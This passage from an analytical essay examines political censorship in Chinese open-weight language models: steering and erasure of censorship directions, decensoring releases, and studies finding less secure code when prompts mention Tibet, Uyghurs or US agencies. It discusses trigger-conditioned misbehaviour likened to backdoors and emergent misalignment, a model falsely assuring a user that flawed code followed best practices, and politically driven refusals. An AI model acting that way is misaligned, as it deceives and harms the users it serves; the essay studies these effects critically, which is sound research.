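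Suppressing political content may harm reasoning less than factual knowledge. Li tested models on obscure facts and found that recall depended on the number of parameters, with no measurable improvement over time among 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Reasoning and other skills, by contrast, have fit into smaller and smaller models. Li concludes that facts and skills are distinct resources within the same parameter budget. If so, a model could lose many political facts and still reason as well as before. But Li's division is a way of accounting for parameters and doesn't show that facts and skills are stored in separate weights, so the two may still overlap.

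Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, even with the junk left in. The first result seems to favour removing text, but it may not apply to political text, because political text makes up a far smaller share of a normal corpus and much of it is useful.

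### Political directions in real models

The study by Jiralerspong and Bricken is also the most direct evidence that political suppression can have its own direction. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B using a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one list of features. They reserved part of the list for features found in only one of the models. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the accusation that China practises "debt trap" diplomacy.

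To test the main feature, the researchers steered Qwen by adding or subtracting the feature's direction as the model wrote. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength for agreement with the Party and for coherence. Agreement rose and fell with the steering, and the answers stayed coherent across the range that changed Qwen's behaviour. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect.

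The model evidently still contained the knowledge needed for the more truthful answer. The feature therefore seems more likely to control how Qwen talks about China than to store Chinese history. If so, a developer could add or remove the official tone with little loss of capability, whereas removing the history would disturb whatever else in the model overlaps with it.

This test did not measure general ability. A model could answer 30 political prompts coherently and still have lost several points in mathematics, and steering a model is milder than permanently deleting a direction. The effect was also not perfectly narrow. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature on prompts about other countries, Qwen's answers mentioned the Chinese Communist Party even though the prompts had not.

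The researchers found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model. This is only partly independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on the base version of Qwen3-8B. The main feature appeared every time they retrained the crosscoder on the Qwen and Llama pair, but the narrower ones appeared less consistently. They had also expected to find features of this kind because of earlier work, and most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

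Changing such a direction can do harm, as happened with a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Weakening the feature stopped the refusals, but the output became much less coherent and the model mostly invented the text it was supposed to recite. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

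Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, went further and erased the concept of politics. They used LEACE, which edits a model's activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept. They defined politics by contrasting 150 politically sensitive prompts with 150 on taboo subjects unrelated to politics. Before the edit, a classifier told the two kinds apart every time. Afterwards, it did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 46% for OLMo 7B, an open American model, and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B.

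They then gave the models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based on censored tweets and on questions that are sensitive in China. Erasing the concept cut Llama's refusal rate from 63% to 15% and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. Llama's refusals therefore seem to have depended heavily on whether its activations marked a prompt as political, though detecting a subject and refusing to discuss it can be separate steps.

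Yadav and colleagues did not test the edited models on mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Their refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical answers, and they give no count of these for the edited models. In another of their tests, 87% of an unedited Llama's answers were irrelevant or nonsensical. The refusal rate could therefore have fallen to 15% because the model now answers political questions, or because it often writes nonsense.

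LlamaGuard 3, a Meta model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, showed the clearest sign of damage. It flagged 44% of the prompts as unsafe before the edit, but failed on every one afterward. PromptGuard, another safety classifier, flagged 95.9% of prompts as malicious before the edit and 95.7% after.

Random overlap cannot explain LlamaGuard's collapse. Even if the edit had removed a different direction at each of the model's 32 layers, the k/d formula would predict a loss of less than 1%. The classifier may have relied on the erased direction, since judging whether a prompt is safe often involves politics. The direction may also have included more than politics, because 300 prompts is a small sample for locating a concept among thousands of dimensions. Erasing a random direction in the same way would show whether the political content mattered or whether any such edit would damage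 LlamaGuard.

### Whether features really are directions

The geometry above assumes that features are linear, which is an idealisation. Elhage and colleagues present linear features as a hypothesis and offer three working definitions of a feature without committing to any of them. They demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some concepts don't fit on a single line. For example, researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle inside language models, and Prieto and colleagues reproduced the circle with their word records. A network could also store information in a nonlinear form that only several layers together can decode, and removing a direction might then leave most of it in place.

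Elhage and colleagues defend the hypothesis by pointing out that linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation. This makes directions a natural format for information, and storing it nonlinearly is probably inefficient. The circle of months is less of a problem than it seems, because a circle lies in a plane. Removing it means removing two directions, which the formula for k directions covers. The steering experiments also add some support, because moving Qwen's activations along one line changed its answers about China much as the hypothesis predicts.

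The calculation of c² holds for any two arrows, whatever they represent. But a set of arrows may not capture everything a model knows about a political subject. If it doesn't, removing those directions will leave some of the knowledge behind, and the formula doesn't estimate the damage from an edit strong enough to remove the rest.

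## What changes when political censorship is removed

Several companies have removed political censorship from finished Chinese models, by training them further or by editing their weights, and published scores from before and after. If censorship was making a model worse at mathematics or programming, its scores on those subjects should rise.

A change in score can combine three effects:

Change in score = R + T − D

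Training a model to remove censorship can restore ability that the censorship suppressed, but it can also teach the model new things and damage other abilities. If the restored ability raises a test score by two points and the other effects lower it by two, the score stays the same and the benefit doesn't show. A control copy trained on harmless text would learn and lose roughly as much from the extra training, so comparing the two copies would isolate the restored ability.

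Removing political censorship from a model cannot restore text that was missing from pretraining, and it may also fail to repair damage from the original political fine-tuning. That fine-tuning may have overwritten weights that helped with algebra, and later training on answers about Tiananmen is not aimed at restoring them.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the political censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 subjects that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages. The company used the classifier to collect 40,000 prompts, produced a factual answer to each with a chain of thought in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

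Human and AI judges then rated answers to 1,000 prompts on frequently censored subjects. They judged about 85% of the original R1's answers to be censored, and none of R1 1776's. The figures were about 73% for DeepSeek's V3 and about 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

R1 1776 and the original model scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on MMLU, DROP and MATH-500. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. The test has 30 problems, so the 1.16-point gap is about a third of one problem. Both scores must be averages over several attempts, because neither corresponds to a whole number of problems. A difference this small on so few problems is not evidence of a loss or a gain.

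The MMLU result is more informative because the exam is much larger. The scores differ by a few tenths of a point, and chance can easily produce a difference of about 0.8 points, so a gain of much more than one point is unlikely. Perplexity's official description of the model, *R1 1776*, concludes that "the decensoring had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". That is reasonable for large effects, though the description mentions no control copy trained on harmless text. The extra training could have hidden a large benefit only if it also did about the same amount of damage in general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, which would be quite a coincidence.

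The style of Perplexity's answers may explain why the training did so little damage. In the safety-tax experiments by Huang and colleagues, training on 1,000 one-line refusals roughly halved a model's average score in science and mathematics. Perplexity used 40 times as many examples, but they included full reasoning like that R1 already wrote.

It is harder to tell whether R1 had already learned the facts that R1 1776 stated. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of Perplexity's biggest challenges, and that the company has not disclosed where it got them. Training on the new answers could have added facts that R1 had never learned. The judges rated how evasive or censored each answer was, so a frank answer with the wrong date could still have passed.

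All these figures come from Perplexity. Outside tests would be useful, because the China Media Project found that a supposedly uncensored DeepSeek model still produced Party propaganda.

### Removals from newer models

A new round of removals in late 2026 mostly involved Alibaba's Qwen models. On 31 October, Interpretic AI released a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B. The company had asked the model Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese and used another language model to judge the answers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that the original model censored its answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, while the modified version censored 4.

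That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it concerns only which topics the model will discuss. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. Its model page describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit" and doesn't identify the judge. The anoni.net article gives no scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge for the modified model, so the release provides little evidence about capability.

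Hirundo, the company that uses unlearning to remove censorship, found a similar amount in another October test. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten answers from one Qwen model on sensitive subjects showed censorship, political bias or propaganda. Hirundo has also modified Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. On ten ordinary coding tasks, the modified model still built working applications as often as the original, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026).

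Hirundo's largest test involved decision models, small models that determine what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) found that many of those built on Qwen are more likely to restrict a request if it concerns China. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction, Perplexity's own decision model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. Perplexity had removed censorship from one Chinese model but was distributing this one with some still in place.

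Hirundo modified 17 of these models and reduced the bias by 46 to 82%, measured on 496 matched pairs of requests. On a public benchmark of 110,520 requests, none of the models lost more than one point of accuracy, and most changed by less than 0.2 points. At 80% accuracy, a difference of about 0.3 points between two independent scores on a benchmark this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so a benefit of half a point would have been visible. But a decision model doesn't have to solve equations or write programs, so its accuracy at sorting requests is a narrow measure of capability.

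The Spanish company Multiverse Computing makes the strongest claim about side effects. In *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), it promises "identical behavior on non-censored prompts". No benchmark can show that two models behave identically, only that any difference is too small for it to detect. The company also says that it added no training data. Such an edit can't teach the model new facts, so T is zero. In July, Multiverse Computing (2026) described similar versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, which it tested with its own censorship benchmark.

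These companies all publish or sell modified models, and they benefit from reporting that removing censorship works and doesn't make the models less capable. As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of Interpretic's results or Hirundo's October results.

The best-documented removal of 2026 is by the American company Nous Research, which released its data and test questions along with the model. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on answers from Inkling, an open model made by Thinking Machines. The training used 29,236 of these answers, according to *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026). Nous Research says it wanted to "reinforce Western values", so it was not aiming for neutrality.

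General performance hardly changed. Razzaq reports that the model's score on Hermes Bench went from 65.77% to 65.60%, a difference Nous considers noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the score rose from 67% to 70%, but Nous doesn't claim to have caused the gain. If the improvement is real, it could come from imitating Inkling, a different model with its own strengths, rather than from removing censorship. Training a copy of Qwen on Inkling's answers to apolitical questions would help distinguish these explanations.

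### Whether the facts were still in the model

Removing political censorship may make a model much better at answering political questions without changing its general scores. How much better depends on whether censorship hid the facts or the model never learned them. Reading the model's reasoning is one way to find out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found sensitive material in DeepSeek's reasoning that was missing from its answers, so the model had evidently learned it. This method does not work when a model gives a stock reply without any reasoning, as R1 did for nearly all the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected.

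Nous's test has 803 prompts on seven themes, such as freedom of expression, democracy and data privacy, and each prompt comes with two to four known facts that a good answer should contain. Grok 4.7 graded the answers with the models' names hidden. An answer gets 5 if it states every fact, and 0 if it states none of them or denies even one. To mark an answer as propaganda, Grok had to quote a phrase that presented the Chinese state's account as fact.

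| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers containing propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

The change from Qwen to Arete was large compared with the variation between runs, about 0.03 points. It was greatest on freedom of expression, where the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44 and the share of answers with propaganda fell from 60% to 1%. But Google's Gemma, a model of similar size whose answers contained hardly any propaganda, scored only 0.26 points higher than the censored Qwen, and GLM 5.3 scored higher than Gemma even though GLM's answers did contain propaganda. Much of what Qwen got wrong may therefore be due to missing knowledge rather than censorship.

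Arete's whole gain over Qwen came from having fewer answers that scored zero because they denied a fact or stated none. Razzaq reports that 359 of Qwen's 803 answers scored zero, compared with 216 of Arete's. Dividing each model's total points by the number of its other answers gives an average of about 4.2 for Qwen and 4.1 for Arete, so when Qwen did engage with a question, its answers were already about as informative as the modified version's.

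We would expect this pattern if Qwen already had the facts and left them out of its answers, but the pattern doesn't prove that. Inkling's fact score is far higher than Qwen's, so Inkling's answers could have taught Qwen facts it lacked. Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, but an answer to one question about press freedom can easily include a fact that another question requires.

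### Recognising a subject and deciding how to answer

Editing a model without training it on new answers avoids this problem. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) used such edits to study how censorship works inside nine open-weight models. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, two were GLM models from Zhipu, and one each came from DeepSeek, OpenBMB and Microsoft.

Frank divides the process into three stages. In the first, detection, the model's activations mark a prompt as politically sensitive. In the second, routing, a learned step determines how the model responds, for example with a full answer, a refusal or the official account. The third is the text the model produces. If censorship works through routing, the model can contain the facts even when it never states them.

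To study detection, Frank trained simple classifiers to distinguish the activations for 24 sensitive prompts from those for 24 matched ones. The classifiers separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models, but this result was uninformative because the same kind of classifier also separated food from technology perfectly and, in Qwen3-8B, even fit randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always some way to divide the prompts.

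A better test trained the classifier on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tried it on a sixth. It was right 94 to 100% of the time in the eight models with reported results, so these models do represent political sensitivity as a general property. The classifier scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, as high as on most of the Chinese models. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B also detected sensitive prompts but refused none of them in English, so a model can evidently detect a forbidden subject and still answer.

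The clearest evidence that censorship leaves knowledge intact comes from an unedited model, Zhipu's GLM-Z1. It gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. The weights were the same, so the language of the question must have changed how the model used its knowledge.

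Frank then removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from the activations of four models. Frank concludes that three of them (GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini) simply answered the questions afterwards. Human raters classified 32 answers from before the edit and 32 from after.

| Type of answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
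| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Confabulated | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% |

The conclusion is stronger than these results justify. The number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, which could easily be chance. The models also had little censorship to remove. In a related test, the three models refused only 4 to 10% of prompts before any edit, and Phi-4-mini is an American model that no Chinese regulator has approved. The experiment does show that the edit didn't make these models less accurate about politics.

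Qwen3-8B refused more often, about 24% of the time. After the edit, it stopped refusing but described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period when Mao allowed criticism. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing facts about the subject along the same direction as the signal to censor it, so removing the signal also removes the facts.

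This would be an example of the overlap between features that the geometry of superposition predicts. Jiralerspong and Bricken got a more truthful answer about Tiananmen from Qwen3-8B by weakening a different direction, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The 96 answers came from edits of several strengths, and the strongest were enough to make the text less coherent, so a milder edit might have done less harm. Removing a direction associated with safety refusals from Qwen3-8B produced no answers that gave the wrong event, but no fully accurate answers either, and well over half were still refusals or evasions.

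A badly chosen edit could also damage abilities that have nothing to do with politics. Before editing, Frank estimated that about 7% of the political direction overlapped with directions for mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, and subtracted that part. Frank compared edits with and without this step in the DeepSeek model and found identical refusal rates. But the main experiments scored answers to political prompts, so they don't measure how much general ability the step preserved.

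Frank also found that counting refusals can make a model look uncensored when it isn't. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But on a scale of agreement with the Communist Party's account, the newer models averaged 5, the maximum, and Qwen3-8B averaged 4.83. A company that removed only a model's refusals could therefore leave in place answers that follow the Party's account.

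AI judges are another source of error. When Google's Gemini classified 96 answers from edited models, it called 43 of them evasive, but a human rater agreed on only 14 of those. Gemini often mistook incomplete answers for politically evasive ones. A judge that makes this mistake would overstate how much censorship remains after removal, and could also overstate how much there was at the start.

Small sets of prompts can be just as misleading. Frank compared how often models censored questions about China with how often they censored similar questions about Western countries, such as one about the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor the questions about China 88 percentage points more often when Frank used eight prompts of each kind, but the gap fell to 9 points when he used 32 of each.

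## Whether political cues damage answers on other subjects

General benchmarks can miss a drop in performance that occurs only when a task on another subject contains a political cue, such as a mention of Tibet. Three companies have looked for such a drop in code, which testers can check for security flaws without making political judgments. CEIAS looked for one in answers about countries other than China.

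### Code for customers in Tibet

The debate about code began with CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 programming tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, producing 30,250 answers per model. It ran the full R1 from the published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have affected the results.

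Another language model rated the security of each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Without any cue, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so the cue added about 20 vulnerable ones.

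That figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate of 19% measured on 250 programs has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if none of the 120 altered prompts had any effect, the highest of their rates could reach about 25% by chance. The baseline would have a similar error if it came from a single version of the prompt. The better evidence is that CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. Random variation would not be concentrated in subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rate for each prompt, so outsiders cannot check how consistent the pattern was.

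The AI judge is another source of error. A CrowdStrike employee rated 85 randomly chosen programs, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Suppose that it catches a share a of the vulnerable programs and correctly passes a share b of the secure ones. If those shares are the same for every customer, then:

Measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

With both shares at 91%, a true gap of 10 points would look like one of 8.2. Random mistakes therefore make a gap look smaller and cannot create one, but biased mistakes could. For example, a program written for a Uyghur group may contain the group's name, and the judge might rate it more harshly because of that. Eighty-five programs are too few to tell whether this happened, since that is less than one for each version of the prompt.

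Some of the failures were serious. Asked for a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code and used invalid syntax, then assured the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administration panel but no working login control, so anyone could open the panel. When CrowdStrike repeated the test, every website had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. CrowdStrike says websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws, but it gives no rate for them.

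Refusals were a larger effect than insecure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. It often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied that it could not help. The model could do the task, but the cue stopped it from giving the result. The user is left without the requested code, but can at least see that the task failed.

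### Code for the US government

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen, which works for the US military and other government agencies, published *What's in America's Code?*, a test of five newer models: four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main comparison was between a neutral request and the same request made on behalf of a US government agency. Mentioning the agency raised Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

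The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes eight tasks. In four, the model wrote new software. In three, it added a feature to existing software, and in one it looked for ten flaws the testers had planted in a program of about 700 lines. The testers combined these tasks with 27 descriptions of the customer, two languages and five longer descriptions of the user. They repeated some tests up to 15 times. The published findings are based on the English prompts.

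That adds up to 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the resulting programs for vulnerabilities. If those programs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customers, each combination would have fewer than eight, even counting all tasks and both languages together. Booz Allen gives no margins of error or significance tests. An increase of 130% is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but increases of 5% and 20% could easily be noise in samples this small.

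Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. If a model refuses some tasks for one customer but not for another, the programs it writes for each come from different mixes of easy and hard tasks, and that alone could make their average security differ.

Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for US agencies, with one version of each request aimed at China and another at Russia. A program to detect Chinese state hackers, for example, had a counterpart for Russian ones. This is a good design because a model that objects to all military or police work should refuse both versions. According to the appendix, every Chinese company's model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That cannot be literally true, since the refusal rates in the main report run from 2% to 80%. The appendix also describes the pattern as holding for all five companies,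 which would include Anthropic.

The models' visible reasoning gives better evidence on some individual refusals. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, its reasoning included that the group is banned in China and that it should decline. The reasoning of MiniMax's model cited a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the requested air-defence software, with six references to software components that do not exist. Booz Allen presents this as a policy that degraded the code, but the rule covered weapons in general, so the example is weak evidence about Chinese politics.

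Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends banning the Chinese models it tested from US government systems and critical infrastructure. It sells AI services to the government, so it has a financial interest in the results.

### Qwen3-Coder before and after an edit

Hirundo's October 2026 study used a stricter measure on a narrower question. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes how the company asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build one web service, in which users register, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then used BaxBench, a public benchmark, to run each app and attack it with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the result did not depend on an AI judge.

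Results depend heavily on how security is measured. According to Hirundo's figures, reported in the Russian trade article *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a common code scanner flagged 2 of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. The scanner result holds only for the set of rules used. Still, a study that relied on such a scanner could have found no gap, or a gap in something other than real security.

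Hirundo collected 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It collected another 380 from neutral prompts, half of which named no customer and half of which named a football fan club. Some prompts also asked for secure code, and these produced 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. Hirundo then repeated everything with a copy of the model that it had modified to unlearn pro-Beijing political behaviour.

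The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, or 133 and 112 of 190. A two-proportion test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. It divides the gap by its standard error, calculated as if both groups shared one true rate p:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The combined rate is 245 out of 380, or 64.5%, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a z of about 2.25. If the customer made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the effect could be large or too small to matter.

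The calculation also assumes that the results include all 190 apps in each group. Luria says the company tested every app that ran. If Hirundo had left out 40 apps in each group because they failed to run, the same percentages would give a probability of about 4.7%, barely within the limit.

The table shows the same test for Hirundo's other two headline results, using the percentages that Antipov reports. The last column shows the result of a separate test of whether the gap shrank by more than chance would explain. All probabilities are approximate.

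| Comparison | Original model | Probability of such a gap by chance | After the edit | Probability of such a change in the gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps, US against Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 0.02 | 56% and 55% | 0.16 |
| Apps that leak secrets, Hong Kong group against neutral | 47% and 37% | 0.02 | 26% and 30% | 0.02 |
| Hackable apps when asked for secure code, US contractor against neutral | 74% and 59% | 0.03 | 49% and 48% | 0.14 |

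All three gaps in the original model are statistically significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. A common correction for multiple tests divides the threshold by the number of tests, and none of the three gaps meets the resulting threshold of 1.7%. That correction is strict, and three gaps in the predicted direction are stronger evidence together than any one alone. But there were more than three comparisons to choose from. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and comparing each pair on two kinds of flaw gives 12 comparisons, not counting the prompts that asked for secure code.

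Hirundo also picked the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. If the main experiment used only new apps, this choice doesn't invalidate the result for that task, because a gap that arose by chance in the trial would tend to disappear in a fresh and larger sample. But the choice means the typical gap across programming tasks is probably smaller than 11 points. If the company reused apps from the trial, the figure is too high even for the chosen task.

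The evidence that the edit repaired the model is uneven. The last column shows a clear change only for the Hong Kong group. Hirundo says all three gaps disappeared, since none was significant after the edit, but a gap can lose significance without reliably shrinking. The anoni.net community also found in Hirundo's appendix that one comparison between the US contractor and a neutral customer remained significant after the edit. Hirundo interprets this as the effect moving from the customer's country to the type of organisation, but the type of organisation could equally have mattered from the start.

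The edited model also wrote safer apps for customers with no political connection. Leaks for these neutral customers fell from 37% to 30%, and when secure code was requested, the share of their apps that could be hacked fell from 59% to 48%. The edit may therefore have changed how the model handles this task in general. Finding out whether the politics of the unlearned material mattered would require a control copy that had unlearned something harmless.

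Luria writes that the experiment proves for the first time that the weakness is in the weights. CrowdStrike had already run R1 from its weights with no filter around it, so there was little doubt about the location. The link to political alignment would be new, and the case for it depends on the edit. Hirundo says that it did not use programming tasks for the unlearning, which makes the link more plausible. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for more details of how the company had removed the bias. A commenter there asked whether the bias was real or random, and pointed out that a warning about someone else's model is a convenient way to promote one's own. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the finding because its business is repairing models.

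Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. No such check appears to have been published, and the anoni.net community had found no replication three days later. The doubts above come from Hirundo's own figures and design. Settling them would require a new experiment on several randomly chosen tasks.

For users of the model, the baseline failure rate matters more than the gap. Uren (2026) observes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half the apps failed even in the best case, so anyone using this code needs other safeguards, whoever the customer is.

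### What might cause the gaps

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on others. The idea comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples where the assistant gave the user insecure code without mentioning the flaws.

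They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Two other copies almost never did: one trained on secure code, and one trained on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a lesson on security. So the flaws alone did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user.

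Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when a request contained a certain marker, and secure code otherwise. These models gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and almost none without it, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Work in 2026 describes a related effect, conditional misalignment, in which a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training. If political training had turned "Tibet" into such a marker, R1 could score well on programming benchmarks and still write worse code when a request mentioned Tibet.

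The analogy is imperfect because Betley and colleagues trained models on bad code and got bad answers to general questions, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires training on political answers to produce bad code. Evading a question about Tibet is also milder misconduct than secretly giving someone a flawed program. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model on Gao and colleagues' approved answers and comparing its code with and without political cues, but nobody appears to have done so.

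One of CrowdStrike's results does not fit this explanation well. It also tested a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, which often showed even stronger biases than R1. Naseh and colleagues found almost no overt censorship in models of that kind. If political training caused the insecure code, the effect must have passed to the smaller model without the refusals and stock answers that usually reveal such training. That is possible, since the smaller model could have learned a negative association with certain groups, but it makes the link to censorship less direct.

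Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain at least the smaller gaps. Any description of a customer changes what a model writes. A model may associate a federal agency with strict security rules, which would explain why Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18% in Booz Allen's test. If such an association can change a score by 18%, the increases of 5% and 20% in two of the Chinese models do not need a political explanation. Models might similarly associate small activist groups with websites that volunteers build in a hurry. Hirundo's fan club is a sensible control for this, because volunteers often build fan club sites too, but it cannot rule out subtler associations.

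The right comparison is with the spread of results across many harmless descriptions. CrowdStrike's prompts include a retailer, a drug company and a European carmaker, and Booz Allen's include a restaurant and a photographer. An extra eight points for Tibet is remarkable if the rates for these customers differ by two points, but not if they differ by ten. Both companies have the data to work this out, but neither has published it.

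A political cue might also do harm by shortening a model's reasoning. R1 gives its stock answers on censored subjects without its usual chain of thought, and CrowdStrike found that models that reason tend to write safer code than similar models that don't. If the word "Uyghurs" made R1 reason less before writing a program, the program would probably be worse, even without any hostility towards the customer. An easy test would be to compare the length of R1's reasoning with and without the cues. This would not explain Hirundo's result, because the version of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo used answers without a separate chain of thought.

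None of the three studies provides evidence of intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess the cause, and Hirundo says in an appendix that its study cannot establish whether the gap is deliberate. Luria's article nonetheless calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the model to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. A deliberate backdoor would be strange, because in Hirundo's test most of the supposed friend's apps were hackable too (59%, compared with 70% for the supposed target).

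These explanations have different implications for capability. If the cause is emergent misalignment or shortened reasoning, the model can still write secure code but fails to when the prompt contains the cue. R1's baseline supports this, because its code for the same 50 tasks was more secure when the prompts didn't mention Tibet. The cue lowers performance on a subject unrelated to politics, as the conditional position predicts.

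### Questions about other countries

The effects are much larger when the task is closer to politics. CEIAS, a think tank, took the idea for its test from a 2026 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which said that DeepSeek concealed important information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda. The test changed only the name of the place in each question, so it can separate two possible triggers. Results should vary by country if a model reacts to China's rivals or friends, and by question if it reacts to the subject.

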